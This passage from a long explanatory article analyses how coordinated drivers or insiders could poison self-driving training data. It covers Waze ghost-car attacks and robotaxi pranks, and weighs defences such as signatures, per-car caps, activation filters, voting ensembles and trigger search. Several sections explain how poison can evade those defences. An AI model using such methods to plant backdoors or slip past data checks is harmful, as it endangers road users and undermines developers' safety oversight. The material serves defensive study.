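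In one test, three slow fake cars kept a traffic jam on the map for 50 minutes while two fast ones, representing honest drivers, passed every ten minutes. In another, a single server ran 1,000 ghost riders along a secluded Texas highway at 15 mph. A jam appeared on the map after five minutes and stayed for the rest of the hour. The researchers worked at night on empty roads and stopped two tests because real users came near.

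False reports of accidents and roadworks also spread from Waze to Google Maps within about two minutes, without verification, but the false traffic jams did not.

Wang and colleagues reached the Waze team through a contact at Google. An update in April 2016 made the app send nearly ten times less location data, by their estimate. That mainly helped against another of their attacks, which used fake cars to follow real users. They considered the fake cars themselves an unsolved problem.

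### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In a performance publicised in early 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 borrowed and rented phones through Berlin in a handcart, and Google Maps showed traffic jams on nearly empty streets. Weckert told CNN that he got the idea at a demonstration, where he noticed that the slow-moving crowd had produced a traffic jam on the map.

His trick was more fragile than it looks in the videos. According to Android Authority, each phone had its own SIM card and was using Maps for navigation, and the jam appeared only while the cart kept moving. If one vehicle drove past at normal speed, Maps showed normal traffic again, so a single real car could cancel out 99 phones. On Waze, three fake cars had overridden two real ones. It isn't clear why the results differed, but the comparison suggests that an attack shouldn't be judged by the number of devices alone.

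Google responded with good humour. A spokesperson said that the company loved seeing creative uses of Maps, "whether via car or cart or camel", and that it had not yet worked out travel by wagon. In 2015, however, Google suspended Map Maker, its tool for public edits to the map, after pranksters added fake landmarks, CNN reports. These included a park in Pakistan shaped like an Android robot urinating on an Apple logo.

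| Case | Devices | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Sinai and colleagues, Waze | 15 fake cars | False jam and a changed route on a closed campus | Apparently blocked about a year after publication |
| Wang and colleagues, Waze | 1 to 1,000 fake cars | False jams on empty roads, for up to an hour | Less location data sent from April 2016; fake cars still possible |
| Weckert, Google Maps | 99 real phones | False jams on nearly empty streets | A good-humoured statement |

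These services were easier targets than a driving model. They accepted reported positions without supporting video, so nobody had to drive anywhere. They also gave the attackers quick feedback. The Technion team failed several times, watched the map and changed its plan until something worked. A group of people driving badly on purpose would have to wait for the next model, perhaps for months, and might still not know whether they had caused any change in it.

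The false jams, however, disappeared within half an hour, while a driving model keeps what it has learned until somebody retrains or replaces it.

### When data earns money

Some networks pay people for dashcam footage or map data, which gives contributors a reason to invent trips. Apps that reward people for being in a particular place create the same incentive. Wang and colleagues mention that users of Foursquare, an app for checking in at shops and restaurants, could fake their location to get discounts. The researchers also sent false positions to Foursquare, Uber and two other apps.

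Someone who fakes trips for money wants the footage to look ordinary so that the network pays for it, and has no interest in changing a driving model. The likely damage is a street recorded in the wrong place or an old clip sold as new, which could corrupt a map but would be very unlikely to teach a car not to give way. However, the methods that get fake trips past a network's checks could also help someone who wanted to do harm.

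### Cones and mass orders

People have also organised against robotaxis, mostly without touching their data. In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel called on people in San Francisco to stop empty robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This "Week of Cone" came just before a July 13 hearing on whether Waymo and Cruise could expand their services (Fortune, 2023). According to an account quoted by Schneier (2023) in *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone*, the group discovered the method by chance, when some members came across a disabled car with a cone on it and wondered whether the cone had stopped it. In Futurism's *End of the Road*, one activist described the aim as pushing back on "tech really taking over our cities".

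Two years later, the prankster Riley Walz gathered 50 people at a dead-end street in San Francisco, where they all ordered a Waymo at once and then didn't get in. SFist (2025) reports that each person was charged a $5 fee, or $250 in total. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same*, reports that Waymo disabled rides until the next morning because of the pile-up.

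In a similar incident in Moscow on September 1, 2022, attackers broke into the Yandex Taxi app and sent several dozen human drivers to the same district, which jammed a major road. Newsweek reports that the company told Forbes Russia it had fixed the vulnerability. According to Carscoops, a spokesperson said the jam cleared in about an hour. Some people speculated about a link to the war in Ukraine. Newsweek wrote that nobody had claimed responsibility, but Carscoops mentions a claim by the hacker collective Anonymous.

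A group of drivers trying to poison training data would have to repeat the same manoeuvre for weeks, with no sign of success. Walz's 50 people had to turn up only once, and could see immediately that the plan was working. The Moscow attackers didn't need the drivers' cooperation.

### Deceiving a car and teaching it

*Interaction Attacks as Deceitful Connected and Automated Vehicle Behaviour* (Fossa, Paparusso and Braghin, 2024) gives a definition that helps to separate these cases. A machine is deceived, it says, when someone outside it deliberately makes its data differ from reality. In an interaction attack, the attacker knows how a car reacts and draws it into a situation where its normal reaction serves the attacker's purpose. The attack depends on the car working normally.

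A recent case in Denver comes close to this. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man who pulls his car in front of Waymos, surrounds them with cones and throws eggs at them. The cars stop because they are meant to stop for obstacles, and they stay because their software treats the cones as marking a closed area. A cone on the bonnet may work differently. The San Francisco activists suspected that it partly blocked the lidar, which would be interference with a sensor.

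As with other attacks on a finished model, none of this changes the car's model by itself. For that to happen, the developer would have to train on the recording, and the new model would have to behave differently towards people who had nothing to do with the attack.

Deliberately bad driving may not count as deceiving the car under Fossa and colleagues' definition. A recording of a real driver who fails to give way is accurate, and the developer makes the mistake later by treating that driver as an example to copy. The ghost riders, however, did deceive Waze, because there were no cars on the road.

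Fossa and colleagues also discuss Millard-Ball's argument that pedestrians will step into the road more freely once they know that self-driving cars always yield. If this became a habit, forecasting models would correctly learn to predict it, and cars might become more hesitant around everyone. The effect could resemble untargeted poisoning, even though the pedestrians would not intend to manipulate the data.

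### Motives and access

Ben Sinai and colleagues list several reasons to manipulate a traffic map, including clearing one's own route to work, sending customers past a restaurant, and wasting a whole country's time and fuel. Most of these reasons don't apply to manipulating a driving model's training data. A commuter, for example, gains nothing from a car that drives badly at angled junctions six months later.

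The people with the strongest grievance against autonomous vehicles mostly lack access to the training data. Waymo has attracted much of the hostility. AI Business' *Self-Driving Cars Attacked By Arizona Residents* (2019) counts at least 21 attacks on its test cars in Chandler, some with knives, rocks or guns. But Waymo's customers don't supply it with their driving data, so an angry motorist could influence its training data only through what its cars observe them doing on the road. Tesla owners can contribute data, but they have paid for their cars and may ride in them once the next driving model is installed.

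Professional drivers are a possible exception. A ride-hailing driver who uses a Tesla has access, spends long hours on the road and may lose work to robotaxis. The car used in the Denver incidents belongs to a company that supplies Lyft drivers, which suggests this motive but doesn't prove it.

So far, organised drivers have mostly used lawful pressure. *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) describes a protest in October 2026, when several groups told a transportation committee about the economic and safety risks of autonomous vehicles. Such pressure can work much better than sabotage. According to Hong, New York's mayor refused to renew Waymo's licence and cited the interests of taxi drivers.

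A competitor might profit from a rival's recall, but it would risk criminal charges and a scandal that could damage trust in its own cars too. It would also need many people to keep the secret. States have more money and could accept a fault that stayed dormant for years, but they would do better to recruit an annotator or break into the developer's systems than to organise a thousand bad drivers.

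### The danger of driving wrongly on purpose

Anyone who poisons data by driving has to do the dangerous thing first. Let $n$ be the number of bad clips the group needs, $s$ the share of its manoeuvres that end up as training clips, and $p$ the chance of a crash each time. The expected number of crashes is then

$$\frac{n\,p}{s}.$$

In the earlier example, a thousand drivers needed to produce 5,000 bad clips. If one deliberate failure to give way in 10,000 ends in a crash, and every manoeuvre becomes a training clip, the group should expect 0.5 crashes on average. If the developer keeps only one manoeuvre in 100, the group has to perform 500,000 of them and should expect 50 crashes. These numbers are invented, but a selective developer clearly makes the attack more dangerous for everyone on the road. The group could reduce the danger by choosing empty junctions, but the clips would then be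 less convincing examples.

The legal risk is also greater than for most pranks. Tangermann reports that the Denver district attorney's office declined to bring charges because it saw no damage and therefore no crime, although Waymo put its costs at about $2,000. *Un homme s'est lancé à la poursuite des Waymo à Denver* reports that the company attributes at least 30 incidents to the same man and has asked for his prosecution. Waymo has gone to court over damage to its cars, and Futurism describes a lawsuit for about $88,000 against a person accused of slashing the tyres of at least 19 cars.

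Refusing to give way is a traffic offence in most places, even if nobody is hurt. If somebody is hurt, it would be very hard to call the crash an accident when the people involved had planned the manoeuvre in messages. The car may also provide evidence, since Tesla can trace a shared collision recording to the vehicle.

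## How can poisoned driving data be kept out of training?

A record of which car made each recording could help investigators after a crash and help a developer keep bad recordings out of training. The developer can also make several other checks before training on the recordings. Most of these checks work fairly well against people who edit data, but much less well against people who actually drive badly, especially if they do so consistently in a situation that few others record.

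### Signed recordings

A car can sign its recordings. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key in a protected chip, and the car's computer reduces each recording to a short string of digits that would change if anyone altered a single frame. The chip signs this string with the key. The developer's server recomputes the string and checks the signature with a matching public key, so it can reject a recording that somebody altered on the way or fabricated on another computer.

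Gupta and Passerone mention that data can be poisoned by intercepting it during collection, and signatures are a good defense against this. They could also expose red squares pasted into images or rewritten steering commands, as long as the developer checks the signatures again just before training, because a check at upload can't catch changes an annotator makes a week later. Labels and rewards don't come from the car, so the developer would need a separate log of who added or changed each one.

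A valid signature proves which car made a recording and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the driving was good. A recording of someone failing to give way can have a valid signature, and so can a recording of the animal billboards in Patel and colleagues' experiment. The chip may also sign false data if somebody has altered the car's software, as anyone can with openpilot.

### Limits on each contributor

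If every clip has a signature proving it came from a real car, the developer can also cap how many clips of one situation it accepts from each car.

In the earlier example, 1,000 drivers each supplied five bad clips of a rare manoeuvre, and everyone else together supplied 5,000 careful ones. If the careful clips came from 5,000 different cars, a cap of one clip per car would cut the bad share from 50% to 17%. If they came from 1,000 local residents with five clips each, the cap would leave the share at 50%. A cap stops drivers from gaining influence by repeating the manoeuvre, but a group with many members can still supply a large share of the clips.

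A Sybil attack evades the cap by making one member look like five. This is expensive if every account needs a real car, but cheap if copies of an app on one computer are enough, as they were on Waze. An app could check identity documents, but that would probably deter many people who only want to share some dashcam footage. The cap also deprives the developer of useful data, since someone who lives next to an unusual junction is the best source of recordings of it.

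Tesla could limit the number of clips it accepts from each car and still keep its promise not to link training clips to their cars. With a technique called a blind signature, a server can give each car a few single-use tokens that the server can later verify but not trace. The car attaches a token to each upload, which lets the server check that the clip falls within some car's allowance without identifying the car. Because the clips can't be traced, the developer can't go back and remove everything that one car supplied.

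### Scoring drivers and checking manoeuvres

A developer could prefer clips from people who drive well overall. This would remove habitually reckless drivers, but members of the group in the example drive badly in only five clips out of 100, so their overall scores would probably be similar to those of ordinary drivers. A separate score for each kind of situation would show that they get this one wrong every time, but that score would be based on five clips per person, and the developer would have to link the clips from each driver. Scores based on hard braking also penalize people who drive in crowded cities, where many of the most useful recordings come from.

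Software can judge the manoeuvre rather than the person by placing the car's path on a map of stop lines, speed limits and priorities and checking whether it broke a rule. This makes it easy to find a car that runs a stop sign. Failing to give way is harder to detect because it depends on the other traffic. A driver who can see that the road is clear doesn't have to stop at a give-way sign, so the safest way for the group to make its clips may be legal.

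The software therefore has to measure how close the cars came to each other. One common measure is the time between one car leaving the point where their paths cross and the other arriving there. A gap of 0.8 seconds suggests that one car cut in front of the other, while a gap of eight seconds is an ordinary turn. Clips from empty junctions would pass this check, but the model might still learn from them to approach junctions too fast.

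An outdated map can make good driving look like a violation, and some real violations, like Tesla's detour round the puddle, are worth keeping. So it's probably better to have a human review flagged clips than to delete them automatically. Rejected clips can still be used to train trajectory prediction.

### An attack or a local custom?

Developers can compare the driving of contributors' cars with that of other motorists, whose cars the attackers don't control. Suppose contributors' cars reach one angled junction 80 times and push in 40 times. The fleet's cameras have also filmed 80 other motorists there, and only four of them pushed in. If the arrivals are independent, the difference is more than six standard errors, which is far too large to be chance. Contributors may drive differently from other people for innocent reasons, but a gap this large would justify a closer look.

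If the other motorists push in just as often, the developer has probably found a local custom. In Pittsburgh, for example, drivers going straight often let the first oncoming car turn left when the light turns green, although the law gives them priority. Recordings of this custom look much like those of a successful poisoning plot, because in both, many people do the same unusual thing in one recognisable situation and drive normally everywhere else.

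Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this problem has no general solution, because nobody can tell a planted pattern from a natural one without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the labels correct. The trained model tended to label a picture of something else as a cat when they added a hat to it. A cat in a hat is unusual but possible, so a filter has no obvious basis for rejecting the picture. Tennis balls worked as a trigger even in the unaltered collection, because of the photographs it happened to contain.

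A developer can compare contributors' recordings with past driving and with the behavior of other drivers. A local driving custom usually goes back years and includes drivers who contribute no data. A sudden change among contributors, at a junction where the road has not changed, is better evidence of coordination. But the developer may have only a few dozen clips of a rare junction, too few for either comparison to be conclusive. *RPP* (2026), which proposes a detector with mathematical guarantees, reports that imbalanced datasets let backdoor attacks succeed with less poisoned data and make existing detectors less accurate and more prone to false alarms.

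False alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. If 10,000 places show unusual driving and ten of them are under attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other places will flag nine places under attack and about 100 where the unusual driving is a harmless local custom.

The developer can decide how its cars should drive at the junction and reject clips that show something else, without needing to know whether they come from plotters or from locals. But someone has to make that decision for each local custom, and a car that ignores the custom may surprise the driver behind it.

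### Statistical filters

Filters look for examples that don't fit with the rest. The simplest check the raw data for outliers, such as an extreme steering angle. Others use a trained network's activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes for each example. Two clips of the same manoeuvre may have similar activations even if their pixels are very different.

Activation clustering takes all examples with the same label or action and sorts them into two groups by the activations they produce in the network. If some of the examples contain a trigger, the network may be responding to the trigger in those and to ordinary features of the scene in the rest, so the poisoned examples may form a small group of their own. The developer inspects or removes that group. But the small group could also consist of legitimate examples of rare situations, such as people driving round a fallen tree.

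A spectral-signature filter finds the direction $v$ in which the activations vary most. It gives each example $i$, with activations $h_i$, the score

$$s_i = \left(v\cdot(h_i - \bar h)\right)^2,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of all the activations, and removes the examples with the highest scores. To see when this works, let ordinary clips have a variance of 1 in every direction, and let poisoned clips lie 10 units away from them in one direction. If a share $\epsilon$ of the clips is poisoned, the variance in that direction rises by $100\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$.

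If 5% of clips are poisoned, the variance rises by 4.75. The direction stands out, and poisoned clips score about 91 on average, while ordinary ones score about 1. But in the example with 1,000 drivers, poisoned clips make up only 0.005% of the dataset and raise the variance by 0.005, which is too little to notice. The developer could run the filter only on clips of the rare manoeuvre, half of which are poisoned. The direction would then be obvious, but poisoned and ordinary clips would get the same scores, so the filter couldn't separate them.

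Both methods assume that poisoned and ordinary examples have clearly different activations. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows this can design poisoned examples whose activations are similar to those of ordinary ones. Some other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples reduce accuracy on clean ones, and attackers can design poison that breaks those assumptions too. PatchSearch, described in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), filters out images poisoned with a patch, so it is unlikely to detect a manoeuvre used as a trigger. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), most defences applied during training do little against clean-label attacks and other poison that looks statistically normal.

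Khaddaj and colleagues' own filter assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

where $g(k)$ is the model's average output on examples with the feature after training on exactly $k$ such examples. For a strong feature, one more example makes a big difference. They illustrated this by adding a red square to 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, changing the labels and training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. A cheaper approximation of the method worked against a variety of standard image backdoors. In driving data, though, the strongest feature might be a red light or the brake lights of the car in front, and a developer wouldn't want to remove those examples.

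Very high detection rates can be misleading. In *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025) built a small network that told poisoned images of traffic signs from clean ones with over 99% accuracy, even when people could barely see the changes. But they had trained it on labelled examples of the same attack, which a developer facing a new attack wouldn't have.

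The attack itself is also unlikely to threaten a fleet, because an attacker would have to control nearly the whole dataset. The attack adds faint patterns to the training images so that the model learns the patterns instead of the signs. When the researchers altered every training image, accuracy on clean images fell from 99.90% to 10.6%. When they left 5% of the images clean, accuracy stayed above 90%.

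A developer that has trusted examples can compare new data with them. *SAGE* (2026), for example, cleans poisoned data according to its similarity to verified examples. To protect the angled junction this way, someone would first have to verify examples of good driving there.

### Smoothing, noise and altered copies

A developer can also train on suspect data in a way that weakens any poison in it. Trajectory smoothing replaces each recorded position with an average of it and its neighbours. If a car's sideways positions are 0, 0, 0.6, 0 and 0 metres, averaging over three points gives 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which reduces the twitch from 0.6 metres to 0.2. Smoothing would hardly change a manoeuvre that lasts several seconds, such as pulling out in front of someone.

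Gradient clipping with noise limits how much any one example can influence the model. For each example, training computes a gradient $g$, which gives the direction and size of the change in the model's weights. Clipping replaces it with

$$g\cdot\min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert}\right),$$

so that none is longer than a chosen limit $C$. Training then adds random noise to blur what remains of each example's influence.

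Chen and colleagues tested both defences on policies with their backdoor triggered by two passing cars, and Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested clipping with noise on trajectory prediction:

| Defence | Backdoor | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Sudden braking (Chen and colleagues) | 100% of runs failed | 21% to 31% failed |
| Smoothing | Sudden left turn (Chen and colleagues) | 100% failed | 100% failed |
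| Clipping with noise | Braking or left turn (Chen and colleagues) | 100% failed | 100% failed |
| Clipping with noise | False forecast, HiVT model (Pourkeshavarz and colleagues) | 91.1% of attacks succeeded | 88.5% succeeded |
| Clipping with noise | False forecast, MMTransformer model (Pourkeshavarz and colleagues) | 78.6% succeeded | 74.0% succeeded |

On the two harder maps, the smoothed policies failed in 24% and 31% of runs against the braking backdoor, not much worse than the clean policy, which failed in about a fifth. On the easy map, the smoothed policy failed in 21% of runs, while the clean policy never failed. Smoothing did nothing against the left-turn backdoor, and Chen and colleagues suggest this is because turning involves both steering and speed. A developer that tested smoothing only against the braking backdoor would have thought it much more useful than it is.

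Clipping gradients and adding noise failed because the poisoned examples didn't produce unusually large gradients. A thousand drivers whose data each shifts the model by a normal amount in the same direction wouldn't produce them either. In the trajectory-prediction study, even the best of several settings reduced the attack's success by at most 4.6 percentage points, or about 6% of its original rate. The defence also made the models slightly worse in ordinary scenes. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues didn't expect smoothing to help against their attack, because the training data don't directly show the movement that later triggers it.

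Developers often add altered copies of their training data, a practice called augmentation, and this can disrupt a delicate poisoning pattern. Hapuarachchi and colleagues added copies of the traffic signs in greyscale, with changed brightness and hue, and with inverted colours. Accuracy rose from 10.6% to 96.05%. But they used a set of clean images to decide when to stop adding copies, and a developer with enough clean images could have trained on those as well. The survey of AI security mentions a related technique, blending training images to dilute a trigger.

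Augmentation can also multiply the poison. Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues, in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned a set of three-dimensional shapes by deleting half the points from some of them. They then trained one classifier on the shapes themselves and another on new shapes from a generative network that had learned from the poisoned set. The figures below show how many more objects of the targeted class each classifier missed because of the poison, as a share of all test objects:

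| Poisoning rate | Original shapes | Generated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

Only half the test objects belonged to the targeted class, so at the highest rate the classifier trained on generated shapes missed an additional 35% of that class. The shapes were computer-aided designs rather than lidar recordings of real roads, so this is weak evidence about any particular driving dataset. But the mechanism is plausible, since a network that learns from damaged shapes will tend to produce more of them. If a developer generated extra versions of its few clips of angled junctions, it would copy the bad driving in them as well as the good.

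### Separate models that vote

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that a limited amount of poison cannot change the result, whatever the poison looks like. One way to get such a proof is to divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and combine their predictions by vote. A poisoned recording can affect only the model trained on its part.

If the leading action has $n_1$ votes and the next has $n_2$, then $K$ poisoned parts can't change the outcome as long as

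$$n_1 - n_2 > 2K.$$

The 2 is there because a poisoned model can move its vote from the leader to the runner-up, narrowing the margin by two. If seven of nine models at the angled junction vote to give way and two vote to go, the margin is five. Giving way still wins by five votes to four if an attacker turns two of the seven, but it loses if the attacker turns three. If the vote had been five to four from the start, one poisoned part would have been enough to change the result.

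*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to offline reinforcement learning and tested it on a simulated highway and two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, dividing the recordings into as many as 100 parts. A fixed rule assigned each trajectory to a part according to its content, so an attacker who added a trajectory couldn't change which parts the others went into.

Even when the vote was safest, the guarantee held only if no more than about 0.02% of the trajectories in Freeway, or 0.01% in Breakout, were poisoned. In both games that is roughly 20 to 25 trajectories, which is about the most the method allows, because a vote among 50 models can't withstand more than 25 poisoned ones. A larger dataset doesn't raise the limit unless the developer also trains more models.

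On the simulated highway, a simple vote among 50 models scored 29.05, about the same as the 28.90 of one model trained on all the data. In Breakout, voting lowered the score from 97.60 to 60.25, although scores varied a lot between runs. Wu and colleagues also tried combining votes from several successive moments. This improved the guarantee in Freeway, where the best action rarely changes, but on the highway the score fell to 13.43 because driving requires quick reactions. The method is also slower. In Freeway, one version with 50 models took 79 seconds to do what a single model did in 2.5.

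COPA works only when the model chooses from a fixed list of actions. Its guarantee on the total reward also requires a simulator that always responds to an action in the same way, but traffic doesn't always do so.

The group of 1,000 drivers would defeat this defence easily. Their 5,000 bad clips would put about 100 in each of 50 parts, leaving no clean model to outvote the others. The developer could assign all of a driver's clips to the same part, but the group's clips would still reach every part. To be sure of outvoting 1,000 poisoned parts, the developer would need more than 2,000 models, and each would train on only two or three careful clips of the manoeuvre. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly criticise certified defences in general for relying on every important feature appearing in many examples, when many important features in real datasets don't.

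Training a separate model on each region's data might work better against a local group. A plot in one city would then poison only one model, and the others could outvote it. However, they would also outvote local driving customs, good or bad. No published driving experiment seems to have tried this.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, get their guarantee from clipping with noise. The more noise they add in training, the less the finished policy can depend on any few trajectories. If $J$ is the expected reward without poisoning and $b$ is the highest possible reward, one version of their guarantee is that the poisoned policy earns at least

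$$e^{-\epsilon}\,(J - b\,\delta).$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how far the altered trajectories can shift the result of training, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.69 and a negligible $\delta$, the policy keeps at least half its reward. The method works with continuous actions like steering and in environments that respond unpredictably.

In Freeway, Liu and colleagues guarantee at least half the reward with up to 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, and give COPA's limit as 0.008%. These percentages make the improvement look larger than it is, because they seem to refer to datasets of different sizes. Liu and colleagues' dataset had 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 of them. COPA's 0.008% would be less than one trajectory in that dataset, but about ten in Wu and colleagues' dataset of 121,892. Going from ten trajectories to 70 is still good progress.

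The noise reduced the average Freeway score from 20.1 to between 16 and 17. In Breakout, the strongest noise reduced the average from 385 to 268. This defence hasn't been shown to work for driving, and a guarantee of half the reward would be weak for a car, which could keep far more than half while failing at every angled junction. The results are consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that clipping with noise failed, because the guarantee covers only as much poison as the noise allows for, and they had poisoned 10% of the data.

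### Tracing and removing bad data

If poisoned data gets through and engineers find a fault, they still have to find the recordings that caused it. Retraining the model without each clip in turn, to see whether the fault gets smaller, would take far too long for millions of clips and would miss a coordinated group. In the squared-error example with 5,000 bad clips and 5,000 careful ones, the model crosses the stop line at 2.5 m/s. Removing one bad clip lowers this speed by only a quarter of a millimetre per second, even though removing all 5,000 lowers it to zero.

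Engineers therefore need to look for groups of clips. When they know where the fault occurs, they can search the dataset for similar situations, for instance with a small classifier like the one in Tesla's patent, and then sort the results by what the driver did. A backdoor is harder to trace because engineers may not know the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues' method flags suspicious training examples without requiring engineers to know the trigger, so it could help if the trigger is the strongest feature.

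If a poisoned clip is found, a record of which car supplied each clip would let the developer check everything else from the same car. The developer also needs to have kept the training data and a record of which data went into each version of the model. Removing the poisoned clips isn't enough if a generator has produced new clips from them, or if an earlier model that learned from them has labelled other recordings.

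The most reliable repair is to retrain the model from scratch without the bad data, which is slow and expensive for a large model. If the developer uses several models that vote, each trained on a separate part of the data, it needs to retrain only the models whose parts contained the bad clips. This saves a lot of work when an insider has altered a few recordings, but none when a large group has poisoned every part.

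Unlearning is meant to avoid full retraining by adjusting the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. Engineers might, for example, train it briefly to do worse on the bad clips while keeping its performance on the rest. This takes much less computation than full retraining, but it may suppress the fault in the situations they check and leave it in others. It can also make the model worse at handling similar junctions.

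Engineers who can't identify the bad clips can add good ones instead. To reduce the bad share in the example from 50% to 5%, they would need 90,000 more clips of the manoeuvre done carefully, and the whole fleet had recorded it only 10,000 times. They could produce some of the extra clips with their own drivers or in a simulator. If they could identify the bad clips, deleting about 4,740 of them would have the same effect.

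## How can a poisoned model be caught before and after release?

Some poisoned clips will probably get past the checks on the data. The developer can still find the resulting fault by testing the trained model, and other software in the car can block some of the model's dangerous commands. After release, the developer can watch for trouble in the first cars to get the update and stop it before it reaches the rest of the fleet.

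### Why an average score can hide a fault

Ordinary tests tend to reveal poisoning that makes a model worse overall. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that a routine accuracy check is also an indirect check for this kind of poisoning. These tests are much more likely to miss poisoning that causes a narrow fault.

Suppose a developer tests each new model on a million simulated scenes, and one scene in 10,000 is an angled junction. The old model fails in 1% of all scenes, or about 10,000 scenes. The new model fails to give way at half of the 100 angled junctions but does as well as the old one everywhere else, so its overall failure rate is about 1.005%. If the failures are independent, chance alone would change the count by about 100 from one test to the next, so 50 extra failures would look like noise.

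The developer could find this fault by sorting the same results by situation. At angled junctions, the old model failed in about 1 of 100 scenes, and the new model failed in 50.

Sorting a million test scenes into categories doesn't help catch a backdoor if none of the scenes contains its trigger, because the model can still do well in every category.

### Tests before release

The simplest defence against the angled-junction plan is a fixed test of that manoeuvre. Engineers write down what the car should do, build many versions of the junction in a simulator and run every new model through them. The number of runs matters if the model picks its actions at random, in proportion to how often they appear in its training data. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, engineers need five runs if the model fails half the time, 29 if it fails one time in ten and 299 if it fails one time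 in 100.

Someone has to think of a manoeuvre before it can be tested, though. A developer could list the junction types on its maps and test each one, but it can't list everything that might appear beside a road.

Engineers can compare the new model with the previous one without a list, by running both on the same recordings and looking for groups of scenes in which the new model does worse. This would catch a poisoned model whose error in ordinary scenes doubles, as MMTransformer's did in Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' experiment, but would probably miss one that scores almost as well as before, like Kalra and colleagues' racing policy.

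Comparing each version with the last also misses a fault that grows slowly. If a group keeps contributing bad clips and each version fails to give way slightly more often than the one before, no single change looks alarming. Fixed tests are better here because they hold every version to the same standard.

Simulated traffic can produce a trigger that nobody thought to test. One of Chen and colleagues' triggers is two cars passing together, which accounts for 0.13% of passing events in real traffic. A simulator that reproduced this rate would need only about 2,300 passing events to have a 95% chance of producing the pattern at least once.

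The resulting failure is easy to overlook, though, on a map where even a clean policy fails in a fifth of runs. Engineers can investigate by replaying the failure with one surrounding car removed at a time. If the autonomous car drives normally when either of two passing cars is removed, and the previous model never failed there, that pair of cars is a good candidate for a trigger.

A simulator contains only what its makers put into it, so one with plain, generic streets would not include Patel and colleagues' animal billboards. A tester could get around this by keeping the traffic light the same and changing everything around it. The researchers in effect ran such a test when they swapped the animals.

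### Searching for a trigger

Engineers can also search for a trigger directly. They choose an action $a^*$, such as hard acceleration, and look for the smallest change $\delta$ to the input that makes the model take this action in many different situations $s_i$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\pi_\theta(s_i+\delta),\,a^*\big) + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert$$

Here $L$ measures how far the model's action is from $a^*$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large change. The engineers repeat the search for other actions. If most actions require changing a large part of the image but changing nine pixels is enough to make the model accelerate, something is probably wrong. NIST's 2025 guidance on adversarial machine learning calls this kind of method trigger reconstruction.

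This search suits a racing game with five possible actions and a small red square as the trigger. It is harder to apply to a driving model that outputs a continuous steering angle, because there is no short list of actions to try. If the trigger is a movement, $\delta$ also has to describe paths that real cars could drive over several seconds, which makes the search much larger.

A successful search doesn't prove poisoning, because clean models have weaknesses too. Emamy and colleagues' simulated attacker found manoeuvres that made an unpoisoned car fail more often. The cause hardly matters for safety, since the developer should fix the weakness either way.

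Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider reliable backdoor detection an open research question and suggest trying several methods that rest on different assumptions. They think an independent third party should audit every production model for backdoors, with confidential access to the model's internals, since an auditor who can only watch the car drive can't do this kind of search. Nobody appears to have published the results of such an audit for a fleet's driving model.

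There is no accepted standard test either. Gupta and Passerone propose that future research develop common datasets, metrics and procedures for measuring how well vehicle vision systems withstand attacks.

Official track tests have a related weakness. Testers use standardised dummy cars and pedestrians on robot platforms, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could tune its system to react to those dummies but not to pedestrians in different clothes. Consumer safety programmes also announce their procedures in advance, so an insider planting a backdoor would know which objects and manoeuvres to avoid as triggers.

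### Independent checks in the car

A poisoned planner can cause a crash only if the car carries out its plan. Many designs put a simpler piece of software between the planner and the car's controls to reject plans that break fixed rules. This software can be conventional code, with no training data to poison.

Suppose a backdoor makes the planner swerve into the next lane while another car is alongside. With lanes 3.7 metres wide and cars 1.7 metres wide, the gap between the cars is 2 metres. The plan moves the car sideways at 2 metres per second, so the cars would touch after one second. The check calculates both cars' positions every tenth of a second and requires at least half a metre between them. The plan breaks this limit at 0.8 seconds, so the check rejects it before the car has moved, and the car stays in its lane.

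Suppose the backdoor makes the car stop gently 40 metres beyond a blind bend. The road ahead is clear, stopping is legal there and no other car is in sight, so the stop passes the check. A driver then comes round the bend at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph). With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, the driver needs 63 metres to stop and hits the stationary car at about 17 metres per second.

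Engineers could add a rule against stopping beyond bends, but they would have to be very careful with any rule that prevents a car from braking, because the planner may have detected a child that the rule's check missed.

Another common rule sets a minimum distance to the car in front. In a simple version,

$$d_{\min} = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

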